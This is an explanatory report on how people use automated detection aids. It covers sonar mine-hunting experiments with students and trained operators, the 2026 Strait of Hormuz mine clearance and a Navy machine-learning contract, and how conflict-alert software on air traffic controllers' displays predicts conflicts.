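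The method also needs accurate probabilities, and a neural network's confidence scores often aren't accurate. At the same confidence level, Guerneve and Mignotte's detector had a higher hit rate on simulated images than on real ones. A cut-off that loses one mine in 20 on the training images could lose more on a new seabed, and the navy could not tell this from the scores. The Belgian approach could help, since a navy with a map of the seabed could set different cut-offs for different ground, or send the analyst everything from ground that the algorithm has not been tested on. An unfamiliar type of mine is harder to guard against, because a specialist algorithm may confidently give it a score too low for it to reach the analyst. Guerneve and Mignotte suggest that operators use a generalist detector to find what the specialist algorithms cannot recognise. They would group similar false alarms,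 such as those from sand ripples or fish, so that the analyst can deal with them together.

Even with the right images in the queue, a choice remains about how carefully to examine each one. *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search* (2023) studied this choice with simulated underwater videos that arrived at random intervals and queued for a person to review. Participants pressed the spacebar whenever they saw a mine, and their reaction time in a simple second task provided an estimate of their workload. A high workload made errors more likely, especially at the normal level of care. But inspecting one video more closely keeps the others waiting. The best level of care therefore depends on the length of the queue and on the reviewer's state, which a count of referred images does not measure.

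## Experiments with sonar operators and detection aids

Researchers in Canada and the United States used simulated searches to test whether a detection aid helps analysts find more mines, as navies expect it to. The Canadians tested students, and the Americans tested military personnel trained for the work. Once practised, neither group detected mines better with the aid than without it.

### Students with an aid as good as themselves

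In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people from Dalhousie University in Canada, most of them students of about 20, played a naval commander about to enter uncharted waters. They looked at sonar images of the seabed. Half the images contained an artificial mine with a realistic shadow. For each image, participants clicked on the mine or on a box labelled "NO MINE". When the detection aid was on, it drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

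After a training block with feedback, the students did four blocks without feedback: two 50-image blocks on their own and two 100-image blocks with the aid. Knocton and colleagues held the aid's sensitivity at d′ = 2.00 and its accuracy at 83%, and changed only its criterion. Every student worked with both criterion settings.

| | Low false alarm setting | High false alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
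| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Marked images that contained a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Unmarked images that contained a mine | 20% | 12% |

The students got 70% of the images right in their first unaided block and 84% in the second, later in the session. With the aid they got 81% right at the low setting and 82% at the high one. Most of the improvement of more than ten points over the first unaided block probably came from practice, though without the second unaided block it would have seemed to come from the aid. A student who copied the aid on every image would have scored 83%, so the students using the aid did about as well as they could have with either the aid or their own judgment alone.

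The students' sensitivity (d′) was reliably lower at the high false alarm setting than in the second unaided block, while at the low setting it did not differ reliably from that block. The evidence against the high setting is weak because the two aided blocks did not differ reliably from each other. Students lost confidence in their own ability at the high setting, and Knocton and colleagues suggest that this led them to rely on the aid and stop checking the images properly. The extra rectangles could also have lowered sensitivity directly, because each one draws attention to a rock that a novice could easily mistake for a mine. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

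Before each aided block, the researchers told half of the students which setting the aid was on and what that meant for its errors. These students trusted the aid somewhat more on every setting. They also kept nearly the same criterion throughout, while the uninformed students became more willing to report a mine when the aid was set to report mines more readily. Keeping the same criterion was better because the number of mines had not changed. However, the informed students' sensitivity, or ability to tell mines from rocks, was no better than that of the uninformed group.

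The script's wording may have been part of the problem. It gave the false alarm rate as 24% or 12% "of the trials", which is double the true figure, since only images without a mine could produce a false alarm. It also left out how often a rectangle contains a mine, which is what a student looking at one most needs to know. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing that information next. It might help, since in a simulated surveillance task with 60 people, those who knew how often the aid's alarms and silences were correct used the aid more appropriately than those who knew its hit and correct rejection rates.

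Trust in the aid did not depend on the setting, which is surprising if false alarms make operators switch their aids off. But with mines in half of the images, about four rectangles in five were correct even at the high setting. If one image in 1,000 contained a mine, the same aid would be right about once in 155 rectangles at the low setting and once in 270 at the high one. The students never worked with an aid like that, so their trust is weak evidence of how much an operator at sea would trust one.

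### How well the pair could have done

Getting 84% right corresponds to a d′ of about 2 for someone equally likely to err in either direction, so the practised students were about as sensitive as their aid. Suppose that the student and the aid each produce a graded amount of evidence about every image, that their errors are independent, and that someone adds the two amounts together. The distance between the averages for mines and for harmless images doubles, from 2 to 4. The random error grows only by a factor of √2, because independent errors partly cancel. The sensitivity of the pair is therefore 4 ÷ √2, or in general

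d′ of the pair = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²) = √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

With mines in half of the images, that is about 92% correct.

This is an upper bound. The student and the aid were looking at the same image, so some of their errors probably coincided. And the aid only gave a yes or a no, with the same rectangle around an obvious mine as around a borderline case. The best way to use such a cue is to lower one's criterion for marked images and raise it for unmarked ones, by an amount that depends on how often the aid is right in each case. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation, from Meyer and Kuchar, for the sensitivity this can achieve if the aid's own criterion is also well chosen:

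√(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid² − 0.3 × d′ of the person × d′ of the aid) ≈ 2.6

That is about 90% correct, and the calculation for each of the two actual settings also gives 90%. A perfect user would therefore have made 10 errors in 100 images, whereas the students made 16 alone and 18 or 19 with the aid.

The table compares some ways of using the aid at its high false alarm setting. It assumes independent errors and a student who, working alone, gets 84% of each kind of image right.

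| What the student does | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the aid | 90% | 24% | 83% | 2.0 |
| Ignores the aid | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2.0 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 87% | 20% | 84% | 2.0 |
| Reports a mine if either of them sees one | 98% | 36% | 81% | 2.5 |
| Adjusts the criterion perfectly to each cue | 91% | 10% | 90% | 2.6 |
| Combines graded evidence perfectly | 92% | 8% | 92% | 2.8 |

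Reporting a mine whenever either the operator or the aid sees one requires no skill in weighing advice, yet it achieves most of the possible gain in sensitivity. This rule scores poorly in the "correct" column only because that column treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which no navy does. However, it produces false alarms on more than a third of the harmless images, so it would be practical only with a stricter aid or an easy way to check what it reports.

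### Trained operators through a night without sleep

Naval operators are often tired when they examine sonar images, because they have already spent hours on the water launching and monitoring the vehicles that record them. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 41 US military personnel with formal training in the task awake for about 24 hours without caffeine or nicotine. They analysed the results of the 36 who had verifiably not slept.

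Each participant searched four long strips of real seabed, at 7 in the morning, 6 in the evening, half past midnight and 7 the next morning. The researchers had added ten artificial targets to each strip. Five were of the primary type, the one that mattered most in that session. The aid drew a dashed circle around possible primary targets. The participant accepted or rejected each circle, classified the object and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Everyone did one search without the aid, half in the first morning session and half in the evening, when they were still alert.

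When rested, participants found 79.4% of the primary targets with cueing and 78.7% without. With 36 people searching for five targets each, the difference is about one target. The statistical analysis favoured "no difference" by about 5.5 to 1, but it does not rule out a modest effect in either direction. Searches took 103 minutes on average with the aid and 89 without. The evidence that the aid slowed people down is weak, but a slowdown is plausible because participants had to make a decision about every circle.

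The next table shows the sessions with the aid. The confidence score is the chance that a correct report received a higher confidence rating than a false alarm, so 0.5 would mean that the ratings did not distinguish between the two.

| | Rested | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
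| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

By the last session the participants' estimated alertness had fallen to 58 on a scale where anything under 70 indicates impairment. They found as many targets as before, and faster. But they became more confident in their false alarms, whose average rating rose from 2.1 to 2.5, while their ratings for real targets hardly changed. This matters because commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy an object.

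The experiment cannot show whether the aid kept tired people accurate, because nobody did the search tired and unaided. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they had access to the operators only during a training period, which was too short to run more nights. In an earlier study of theirs, trained people kept up their performance through a similar night without an aid, so they think expertise and practice are more likely to explain the accuracy. The fall in trust is also hard to interpret because the tired sessions always came last. Participants may have trusted the aid less because they were exhausted or because they had by then seen many more of its mistakes.

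Participants rejected about a fifth of the correct cues. Smith and colleagues built the aid to mark a high proportion of the primary targets, so most of the targets that participants missed in the aided sessions were probably already circled. (The scoring exaggerates this a little, since participants who reported a target but rejected its circle got no credit for it.) If so, the main difficulty was recognising targets, and the circles helped only with finding them.

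Rested participants had false alarm rates of 82% with cueing and 80% without. Smith and colleagues counted a correct rejection only when someone correctly labelled another type of target or rejected a wrong cue. They did not count the large areas of seabed that participants rightly scrolled past, so the rates don't mean that participants reported four fifths of the rocks. This choice also lowers the study's measure of sensitivity, which was about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The comparison between aided and unaided searches is more useful than either figure alone, although it is slightly uneven because participants with cueing had to judge cues as well as objects.

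For security reasons, Smith and colleagues do not disclose the aid's hit and false alarm rates, which they matched to systems in service. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much better the trained operators could have done with perfect use of the aid, as they can for the students. Knocton and colleagues faced the same secrecy and had to choose their own settings, so it is unclear whether a working sonar aid is closer to their low false alarm setting, their high one, or well outside both.

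### Why people make poor use of good advice

The students' failure to benefit from their aid fits a wider pattern. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments in which 113 people in Australia judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. They had an aid with a d′ of 3, knew that it was right 93% of the time, and learned after every image whether their own answer was right.

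The participants got about 84% right alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have got 93% by copying the aid and more than 95% by using it perfectly. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with the predictions of seven strategies, from combining the two judgments ideally to settling disagreements by coin toss. The participants' sensitivity most closely matched the prediction of a poor strategy, in which the person defers to the aid on randomly chosen images, with the share of images equal to the aid's accuracy.

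Under strategies like this one, a person and an aid together perform somewhere between the levels each would reach alone. That would explain why the dot-sorters gained from their aid and the Canadian students did not. An aid much better than its user can improve the user's performance even if they use it badly, but an aid only as good as its user helps only if the user knows when to rely on it.

Bartlett and McCarley's participants needed less evidence to say "orange" after the aid's advice was "orange". This adjustment was in the right direction, but it was much smaller than it should have been with an aid that was nearly always right. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested whether people always adjust their criterion too little or instead defer to the aid on some trials and ignore it on others. A mixture of the two explanations fitted the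 data best.

Smith and colleagues suggest showing operators the aid's confidence in each cue, but Bartlett and McCarley found no clear advantage in this extra detail. Participants' d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in two of their experiments where the aid gave a numerical rating of its evidence, and by 0.55 in the one where it gave only a colour. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019) also found similar performance across formats. However, the participants in the dot experiments had little training in what the ratings meant, and other researchers have found benefits from graded cues. A navy could reasonably try graded cues with analysts who have months to learn how an aid behaves, as long as it measures whether the cues help.

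*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people come close to the best possible performance when an aid is barely better than chance, but fall far short of it when the aid is reliable. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, explains that the best way to use a worthless aid is to ignore it, which people who underuse every aid will do anyway. In absolute terms, people still did better with aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time than with one that was right 60% of the time.

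*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found the same inefficiency outside coloured-dot tasks, in people deciding whether two photographs showed the same face. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of human collaborators were considerably more efficient than people paired with an aid, so the problem isn't simply that people are bad at combining opinions. The difference may be because two people can discuss how sure they are and why, whereas a person can't question a rectangle on a screen, but McCarley's comparison doesn't establish this.

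*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a mathematical analysis, concludes that whether designers should show people a machine's advice depends on how accurate the machine is. If its accuracy is too low, its advice should stay hidden. In a middle range people should see the advice, and above that range the machine should decide alone. Judged only on accuracy, the dot-sorting aid belongs in the top range, because people using it did worse than the aid alone. The analysis also shows that a person and a machine can do better together without a more accurate machine, if engineers train the machine to supply what the person lacks. For sonar, that could mean training an aid on the mines that analysts tend to miss, even if it then misses some that they find easily.

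### Adding a second adviser

On a ship, a sonar operator may get advice from a colleague as well as from a detection aid. In 2023, researchers at Dalhousie reported an experiment in which 50 students judged sonar images with advice from an aid and from a "co-commander" in the next room. The co-commander was actually a member of the research team, and the advice came from a program. Students gave a first impression of each image, saw both pieces of advice, and then gave a final answer.

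The aid was wrong on about 31% of the images. For half of the students, most of its errors were false alarms, and for the other half, most were misses. The co-commander was wrong on 27%, with equal numbers of each kind of error. Trust in the aid fell during the session by about the same amount in both groups. Students whose aid mostly missed mines trusted the co-commander more, though the difference was barely statistically significant, and became more confident in themselves over the session. The report suggests that these students noticed mines the aid had left unmarked and gave themselves and their colleague the credit. If that is right, a navy that judges an aid by asking operators whether they trust it could overlook some of its effects. The report covered only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether either group found more mines.

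A second adviser can also make it easier for the operator to ignore advice. When there are only two possible answers and the advisers disagree, one of them must agree with the operator's first impression, giving it a two-to-one majority. In an earlier X-ray screening experiment, *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, people made little use of either adviser.

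*Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior* (Marques Mourato and Boidot, 2026) describes a French naval academy experiment in which sonar analysts of varying experience classified images with advice from two people and an AI. The main results have yet to appear, but the summary reports that fairly simple models can predict how analysts respond to the advice. Work at Dalhousie has moved on to simulated control rooms for Arctic surveillance, where participants decide when to act on an AI's advice and when to confer with one another (Dalhousie University, *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada's sovereignty together*, 2026).

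A second analyst may be more useful for settling disagreements than for giving more advice. The first analyst and the aid would each classify every image without seeing the other's answer, and the second analyst, who would see neither answer, would decide the images on which they differed. Nobody would have to judge when to trust the aid, which people do badly. In one comparison using ten datasets, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting misinformation, a similar arrangement did better on all ten than showing people the machine's advice.

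If the analysts were as accurate as the Canadian students, the aid was at its high false alarm setting and errors were independent, this arrangement would get about 93% of the images right, and the second analyst would have to look at 28% of them. On a real seabed, where almost every image is harmless, the second analyst would have to look at about 32% of images at that setting and 24% at the low one. That is a lot of extra work for a ship with few analysts, and most of it would involve looking at rocks.

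## Mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran said it had mined the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and gas used to pass. US forces spent more than four months clearing the main shipping lanes. They were searching for real mines, unlike the sonar operators in the experiments, and tankers were waiting to use the route. But the operation has produced much less evidence than those experiments about how well people and machines share the work, because the US military has published almost nothing about what its vehicles and analysts found.

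### April to August

Iran warned ships about mines on 9 April and advised them to take another route. Two US destroyers entered the strait two days later to begin the clearance, according to Task & Purpose. CENTCOM, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, announced that underwater drones would join them within days. Bryan Clark, a retired naval officer, told gCaptain, a shipping news site, that two or three weeks might be enough to clear the strait, while SOFX's *Italy Ready to Join Hormuz Task Force* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was disputing an estimate of six months. The clearance took about four and a half months, according to Kazianis's *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (2026).

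The Financial Times published the fullest account of the work, which Stephen N R summarises in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles scanned the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found a suspicious object, a few divers could go out in an inflatable boat, swim to it, attach a charge and detonate it. Robotic underwater craft could also destroy mines. The teams worked mostly at night, and nobody has reported any US casualties. The Jerusalem Post, citing the same report, adds that the three US ships that normally hunt mines in the Gulf had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June.

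Britain and France planned to lead a multinational mine clearance within days of a US-Iranian agreement to reopen the strait (Bloomberg, *UK and France Finalize Postwar Hormuz Mine-Clearing Mission*, 2026). A British specialist force reached the region in June (Schuler, *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East*, 2026), and Italy's navy chief described a plan to send two minesweepers with an escort and a supply ship (The Financial Express). New attacks on shipping in July set back the British and French plans (Bloomberg, *Hormuz Strikes Threaten Progress on Europe's De-mining Mission*, 2026). The accounts of how the lanes were cleared mention only US forces and private contractors.

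On 25 August President Trump announced that the US Navy had removed or detonated every mine in the strait's international waters. Two days later Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, made a narrower claim, as Schuler (2026) pointed out in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*. Cooper spoke only of the traffic separation scheme, the established one-way lanes for merchant ships, and credited Navy divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft from four services. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports instead that the military hired private companies to remove or detonate the mines. The two accounts could both be true if the contractors did part of the work, but neither describes the work as divided.

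It is also unclear how many mines there were. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, estimated in June that Iran had placed about 80 in important lanes. Axios reports that the Navy's drones found more than 100 objects that might be mines. Cooper gave no total for the mines removed, and the Financial Times could identify only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey ship in May. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether most of the objects the drones found were mines or scrap.

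### Who did each step

The table sets out what the published accounts support.

| Step | Who or what did it | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles with sonar | How many passes they made, and over what area |
| Reading the images | Unknown | Whether analysts, software or both chose the suspicious objects |
| Identification | Probably divers, at least for some objects | How often a vehicle's camera was enough |
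| Decision to destroy | Probably a person | Who had the authority, and how much evidence they needed |
| Destruction | Divers with charges, possibly robotic craft, and contractors according to Axios | How many mines each of them destroyed |
| Declaring the route safe | Military commanders and the president | What standard they applied |

The second row is the most important gap, because divers won't visit a mine that is missed in the images. The Navy's explosive ordnance disposal companies, the units that deal with bombs and mines, usually combine divers and unmanned systems with "skilled operators and mission analysis personnel", according to War on the Rocks. These operators and analysts probably helped read the images from Hormuz, but they may have seen only what software passed to them.

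The number of suspicious objects on the Navy's list is another hint that the list may have been filtered. Ten nautical miles of the two lanes, each about two miles wide, cover 40 square nautical miles. At 15 harmless objects per square nautical mile, the upper limit of the Navy's lowest grade of seabed clutter, that area would contain 600. The Navy's list had a little over 100 for the whole scheme. Either the seabed there is unusually bare, or a person or program had already rejected most of the candidates. If so, nothing public shows how the Navy checked the rejected objects.

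An operator can also identify and destroy a mine without sending a diver. The Archerfish, which gCaptain described in April as one of the Navy's options, is a remotely operated device about two metres long that carries an explosive charge. It sends video through a cable to an operator on the surface, who can look at the object before deciding whether to blow it up. Each device costs tens of thousands of dollars and works only once, so false alarms are expensive. The Navy's use of it in the strait has not been confirmed.

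### The Domino contract

In late April, during the clearance, the Navy awarded a contract worth up to $99.7 million to Domino Data Lab, a software company in San Francisco. Stone reported for Reuters that the contract expands the company's role in Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), a programme meant to make mine detection faster, more accurate and less dependent on sailors. Domino's software combines data from sidescan sonar, cameras and other sensors. The Navy uses it to monitor how its detection models perform in the field, find their failures and send out corrected versions. The software therefore mainly trains and maintains detection models, and how well it finds mines depends on the models the Navy runs through it.

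These models need retraining because a neural network learns what a mine looks like from labelled examples. Guerneve and Mignotte's mines-only network, for example, did poorly on other man-made objects. A mine of a different shape casts a different shadow. Rock, ripples or mud change the background, and a different sonar changes the whole image. A navy that moves its vehicles to a new sea therefore has to collect images there, have people label them, retrain the model, test it and load it onto the vehicles. It then has to watch for mistakes and repeat the process.

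Before Domino became involved, an update for new mines could take up to six months, according to Stone. Domino says it has cut this to days. Thomas Robinson, the company's chief operating officer, gave the example of vehicles that were trained on Russian mines in the Baltic but are needed in Hormuz. With Domino, he said, the Navy "could be ready in a week rather than a year".

The report gives no measurements to support either figure. The old process takes six months in one version and a year in the other. "Up to six months" is a maximum, so comparing it with a typical update today would exaggerate the gain. The report also omits when timing starts and stops, how many updates Domino timed, and how many mines the updated models found. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

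Some of the claimed saving is plausible. Good software can shorten the time engineers spend moving data, retraining models and distributing them, and in a large organisation much of a six-month cycle may have been waiting. But software can't supply pictures of a mine that nobody has recorded. It also can't speed up testing at sea much, because laying and surveying dozens of dummy mines takes time however fast the computers are. If Domino measures only the time until the new model reaches the vehicle, "days" could be accurate even if the model is poor.

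A fair test would give the old process and the new one the same images of an unfamiliar mine. It would measure how long each takes to produce a model that achieves a required hit rate and false alarm rate on a seabed for which neither had data. The Hormuz clearance cannot replace such a test, because accounts of it do not mention Domino or identify the models the vehicles carried.

### Specialised forces and unmanned systems

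Robinson told Reuters that mine hunting "used to be a job for ships" and is becoming one for AI. In September, two retired members of the Italian navy, Admiral Massimo Vianello and Master Chief Petty Officer Giovanni Giorguli, argued in *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force* that navies still need specialists. They start from the point that a mine works through uncertainty as well as explosives. Even old mines slow a fleet down and tie up sonar, vehicles, ships and trained people that cost far more than the mines do. Before ordinary traffic can return safely, someone has to verify formally that the route is clear.

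Vianello and Giorguli also argue that a strait that a navy considers passable may remain closed to trade in practice, because shipowners and insurers make their own judgments. Scott Savitz makes the same point in RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026): "the number of mines you need to create an effective minefield is zero". Vianello and Giorguli conclude that a navy has to restore confidence as well as remove the threat, and that restoring confidence requires a credible mine countermeasures force that it can send to a war zone.

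Events in the strait are consistent with this argument but don't prove it, because mines were only one of the dangers to ships. The Financial Times reported that insurance could cost ten times as much as before the war, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker. But US officials told Axios in August that Iranian drones and missiles had hit around 2% of the more than 500 ships that used the southern channel in the previous 30 days, or about ten. Insurers would charge a lot for that risk even if everyone agreed there were no mines.

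The main argument for unmanned clearance is that it keeps people out of minefields. David Chase, a retired captain and deputy director of the US Navy's Expeditionary Warfare Division, made this argument at a conference in February, according to AFCEA's *Autonomous Systems May Take Man Out of Minefields for U.S. Navy*. Kevin Donegan, a former commander of the US fleet in the Gulf, said that the retirement of the minesweepers "was never a concern to me" because newer technology had replaced them, according to JINSA. On this view, vehicles that scan the seabed in a grid can do the part of the work that once required a crew to sail over the mines.

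The Hormuz clearance at least partly supports Donegan's view of the ships. The Navy surveyed the lanes and declared them clear while its dedicated ships were elsewhere for much of the time, although it might have finished sooner with them. The clearance does not support his view of the divers. Bill Hamblet, a retired US Navy captain, told the Financial Times that a sonar detection is usually followed by a diver "who's got to get in the water and approach the mine". Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations*, had also found that people were still necessary in some cases. So the 2026 clearance is better evidence against relying on crewed minehunting ships than against keeping specialist crews. Vianello and Giorguli could accept much of this, since they count autonomous vehicles among the resources a mine force needs.

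The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Mine Gap* (2026) pointed out in March that the Navy's whole dedicated mine force in the region was three ships, two of which had apparently gone to Malaysia. The four remaining older minesweepers were committed to the Pacific. A few teams of divers with portable vehicles can clear one strait in four months, but this doesn't show that they could clear two at once.

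### Declaring a lane safe

A search can find nearly all the mines in a lane and still be very unlikely to find all of them. If there are N mines, and the Navy has the same chance p of finding and removing each one, independently of the others, then

chance that no mine remains = p^N

The table takes the estimate of 80 mines.

| Chance of removing each mine | Mines left on average | Chance that none remains |
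|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 2% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.75% (two independent searches at 95%) | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.08 | 92% |

To be 95% sure that the lane is empty, the Navy would have to remove each mine with a probability of about 99.94%. No sonar result described so far comes near that in a single pass. In the table, a second search greatly raises the chance of an empty lane, but only because the calculation assumes that it misses different mines. A mine buried in mud may be invisible on every pass. If 2% of mines are like that, the chance of an empty lane can't rise above about 20%, however many times the vehicles search with the same sonar. The second search should therefore use another angle, another type of sensor, or an analyst who hasn't seen the first results.

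Ships that pass safely also provide some evidence. By the end of November CENTCOM had counted more than 4,000 merchant ships that crossed the strait under US protection. If none of them hit a mine, and each crossing were an independent test, the risk per crossing would be below about 1 in 1,300, with 95% confidence. About 138 ships a day crossed in 2025, and at that rate a risk of 1 in 1,300 would still mean a strike roughly every ten days. The crossings also weren't independent, since many ships followed the same track. Some ships used the southern channel instead of the cleared lanes, and some mines explode only after a set number of ships have passed.

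This may explain why officials issued such different statements about the same strait. On the day of Cooper's announcement, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships, warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes. It kept its mine danger areas in force and reported that surveys were continuing. Even after the Navy cleared every mine it knew about, some risk could remain from mines it had not found, and an adviser to merchant ships has good reason to demand more evidence before dropping a warning.

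A declaration also goes out of date if new mines are laid. On 30 August, days after Cooper's announcement, US forces struck launchers on an Iranian island that, according to the US military, were about to fire mines into the strait. A tanker executive told the Financial Times that small boats cross every night and that putting a mine back "doesn't take much". JMIC (2026) still rated the threat in the strait as severe in its advisory of 12 November, and told mariners to watch for attempts to lay mines in and beside the lanes. US-assisted traffic was averaging about 34 ships a day.

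Iran kept announcing that ships had hit mines. CENTCOM denied such claims in October, according to *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'* (Hilotin), and naval experts doubted them in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026). *Iran says ships hit mines in Hormuz, warns vessels to coordinate passage* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards' navy said on 25 November that two tankers had struck mines and caught fire on a route it had not authorised. Maritime security authorities had not confirmed this by 30 November, when *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reported that a US aircraft had destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat the day before. CENTCOM said the boat was trying to lay mines and that the main routes were still clear.

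At the start of December, the safety of the shipping lane therefore depended on US forces spotting every boat that tried to mine it again. Whenever they might have missed one, the Navy would have to repeat the survey. The summer's sonar images should make that quicker by providing a baseline for change detection.

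## Conflict alerts on air traffic controllers' displays

An air traffic controller and the conflict alert software both search the same traffic for conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to come too close. The controller is responsible for finding and preventing conflicts, and the alert is a safety net for those the controller has overlooked or underestimated. Like the detection aid that Canadian sonar operators switched off, the software repeats a search that a person is already making. But there is a stronger case for giving the software a separate role, because it keeps checking every pair of aircraft while the controller is busy with one of them.

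### What the controller sees and does

Each controller looks after a sector, a block of airspace with its own radio frequency. The display shows the sector from above, with a symbol at each aircraft's position. A data block, a few short lines of text beside the symbol, gives the aircraft's call sign, altitude and other details such as its speed. The flight plan, on a screen or a paper strip, gives the intended route and altitude. The display shows altitude only as a number, so two symbols that meet may belong to aircraft thousands of feet apart.

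En route, between the areas around airports, controllers normally keep aircraft either at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. Near airports, the horizontal minimum is usually 3 nautical miles. To maintain separation, controllers have to predict where each aircraft will be some minutes ahead, without knowing exactly how fast it will fly or climb. *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1*, by Loft, Bolland and colleagues, assumes that controllers allow for a range of speeds and climb rates. If two aircraft might come too close, the controller can tell a pilot to climb, descend, turn or change speed. In milder cases, a traffic advisory, which tells the pilot where the other aircraft is, may be enough.

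When an aircraft approaches the edge of a sector, the controller hands it over to the next sector's controller. The receiving controller accepts it on the computer, and the first controller tells the pilot to change radio frequency, sometimes several minutes later. In between, the computer lists the aircraft under a controller who can't yet talk to the pilot. If an alert comes then, each controller may leave it to the other. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cites three accidents that happened within minutes of a handover, with some doubt about who was responsible.

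### How the software predicts a conflict

Real alert programs are complicated, but most of them do something like this:

1. Take each aircraft's latest position, speed, direction and rate of climb or descent.
2. Extend each track into the future as far as the look-ahead time, which is usually two minutes according to the reference article *Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA)*.
3. For each pair of aircraft, compare the predicted horizontal and vertical distances with two thresholds. There is a conflict only if both distances are too small at the same moment.
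4. Filter the result, for example by waiting until the conflict has appeared in two of the last three radar updates, so that one inaccurate position doesn't set off an alert.
5. Make both data blocks flash and, at some facilities, sound a tone.

The alert thresholds near airports are much smaller than the separation standard, because aircraft there routinely fly close together. *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, a NASA paper by Tang, gives them as 1.2 nautical miles and 375 feet in most of the area, and half a mile and 275 feet near the runway. An alert near an airport may therefore come after the aircraft have lost standard separation.

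Many unnecessary alerts come from the second step. Suppose aircraft A is flying level at 33,000 feet. Aircraft B is descending through 35,500 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, and the controller has cleared it to stop at 34,000. In 45 seconds the two will be less than 5 miles apart horizontally. If the software has no record of the clearance, it extends B's descent in a straight line, through 34,000 feet after 45 seconds and down to A's altitude after 75. The predicted horizontal and vertical distances are then both too small, so the data blocks flash. B levels off as planned, 1,000 feet above A, and the alert stops without the controller having to act.

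Adding the cleared altitude to the calculation would prevent this false alarm but could also hide a real conflict. If B's pilot misheard the clearance as 33,000 feet, software that assumed B would stop at 34,000 feet would give no warning until B had passed through that altitude and was 30 seconds from A's. The straight-line prediction would have warned the controller 45 seconds before the aircraft lost separation.

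SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European research partnership, found a way to keep most of both benefits. Its *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters* describes software that uses the altitude the pilot has selected in the cockpit, which the aircraft transmits automatically. If a pilot misheard and selected 33,000 feet, the alert would sound. The partnership says the software can also catch a controller who has cleared an aircraft to the wrong altitude, even before the aircraft starts to climb or descend. The reduction in false alarms was modest, though. The partnership reports a rate 15% lower than the existing system's in tests with real traffic data.

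### Warning time against false alarms

The look-ahead time must be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, read the data blocks, choose an action and radio it to the pilot, and for the aircraft to respond. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that this requires at least 20 seconds, and probably more. A radio exchange about a manoeuvre takes about 11 seconds on average, and an aircraft about to land needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. Experts who advised Tang suggested 40 seconds for a controller working near an airport.

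A longer look-ahead gives controllers more time but makes the prediction less accurate. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute. If it makes a planned 20-degree turn that the software has no record of, a straight-line prediction will be about 2.7 miles off to the side after one minute and 5.5 miles after two, which is more than the separation standard. Similarly, in its descent, aircraft B could set off an alert only in the last 1,000 feet before it levelled off if the look-ahead was 30 seconds, but from 4,000 feet above that level if it was two minutes.

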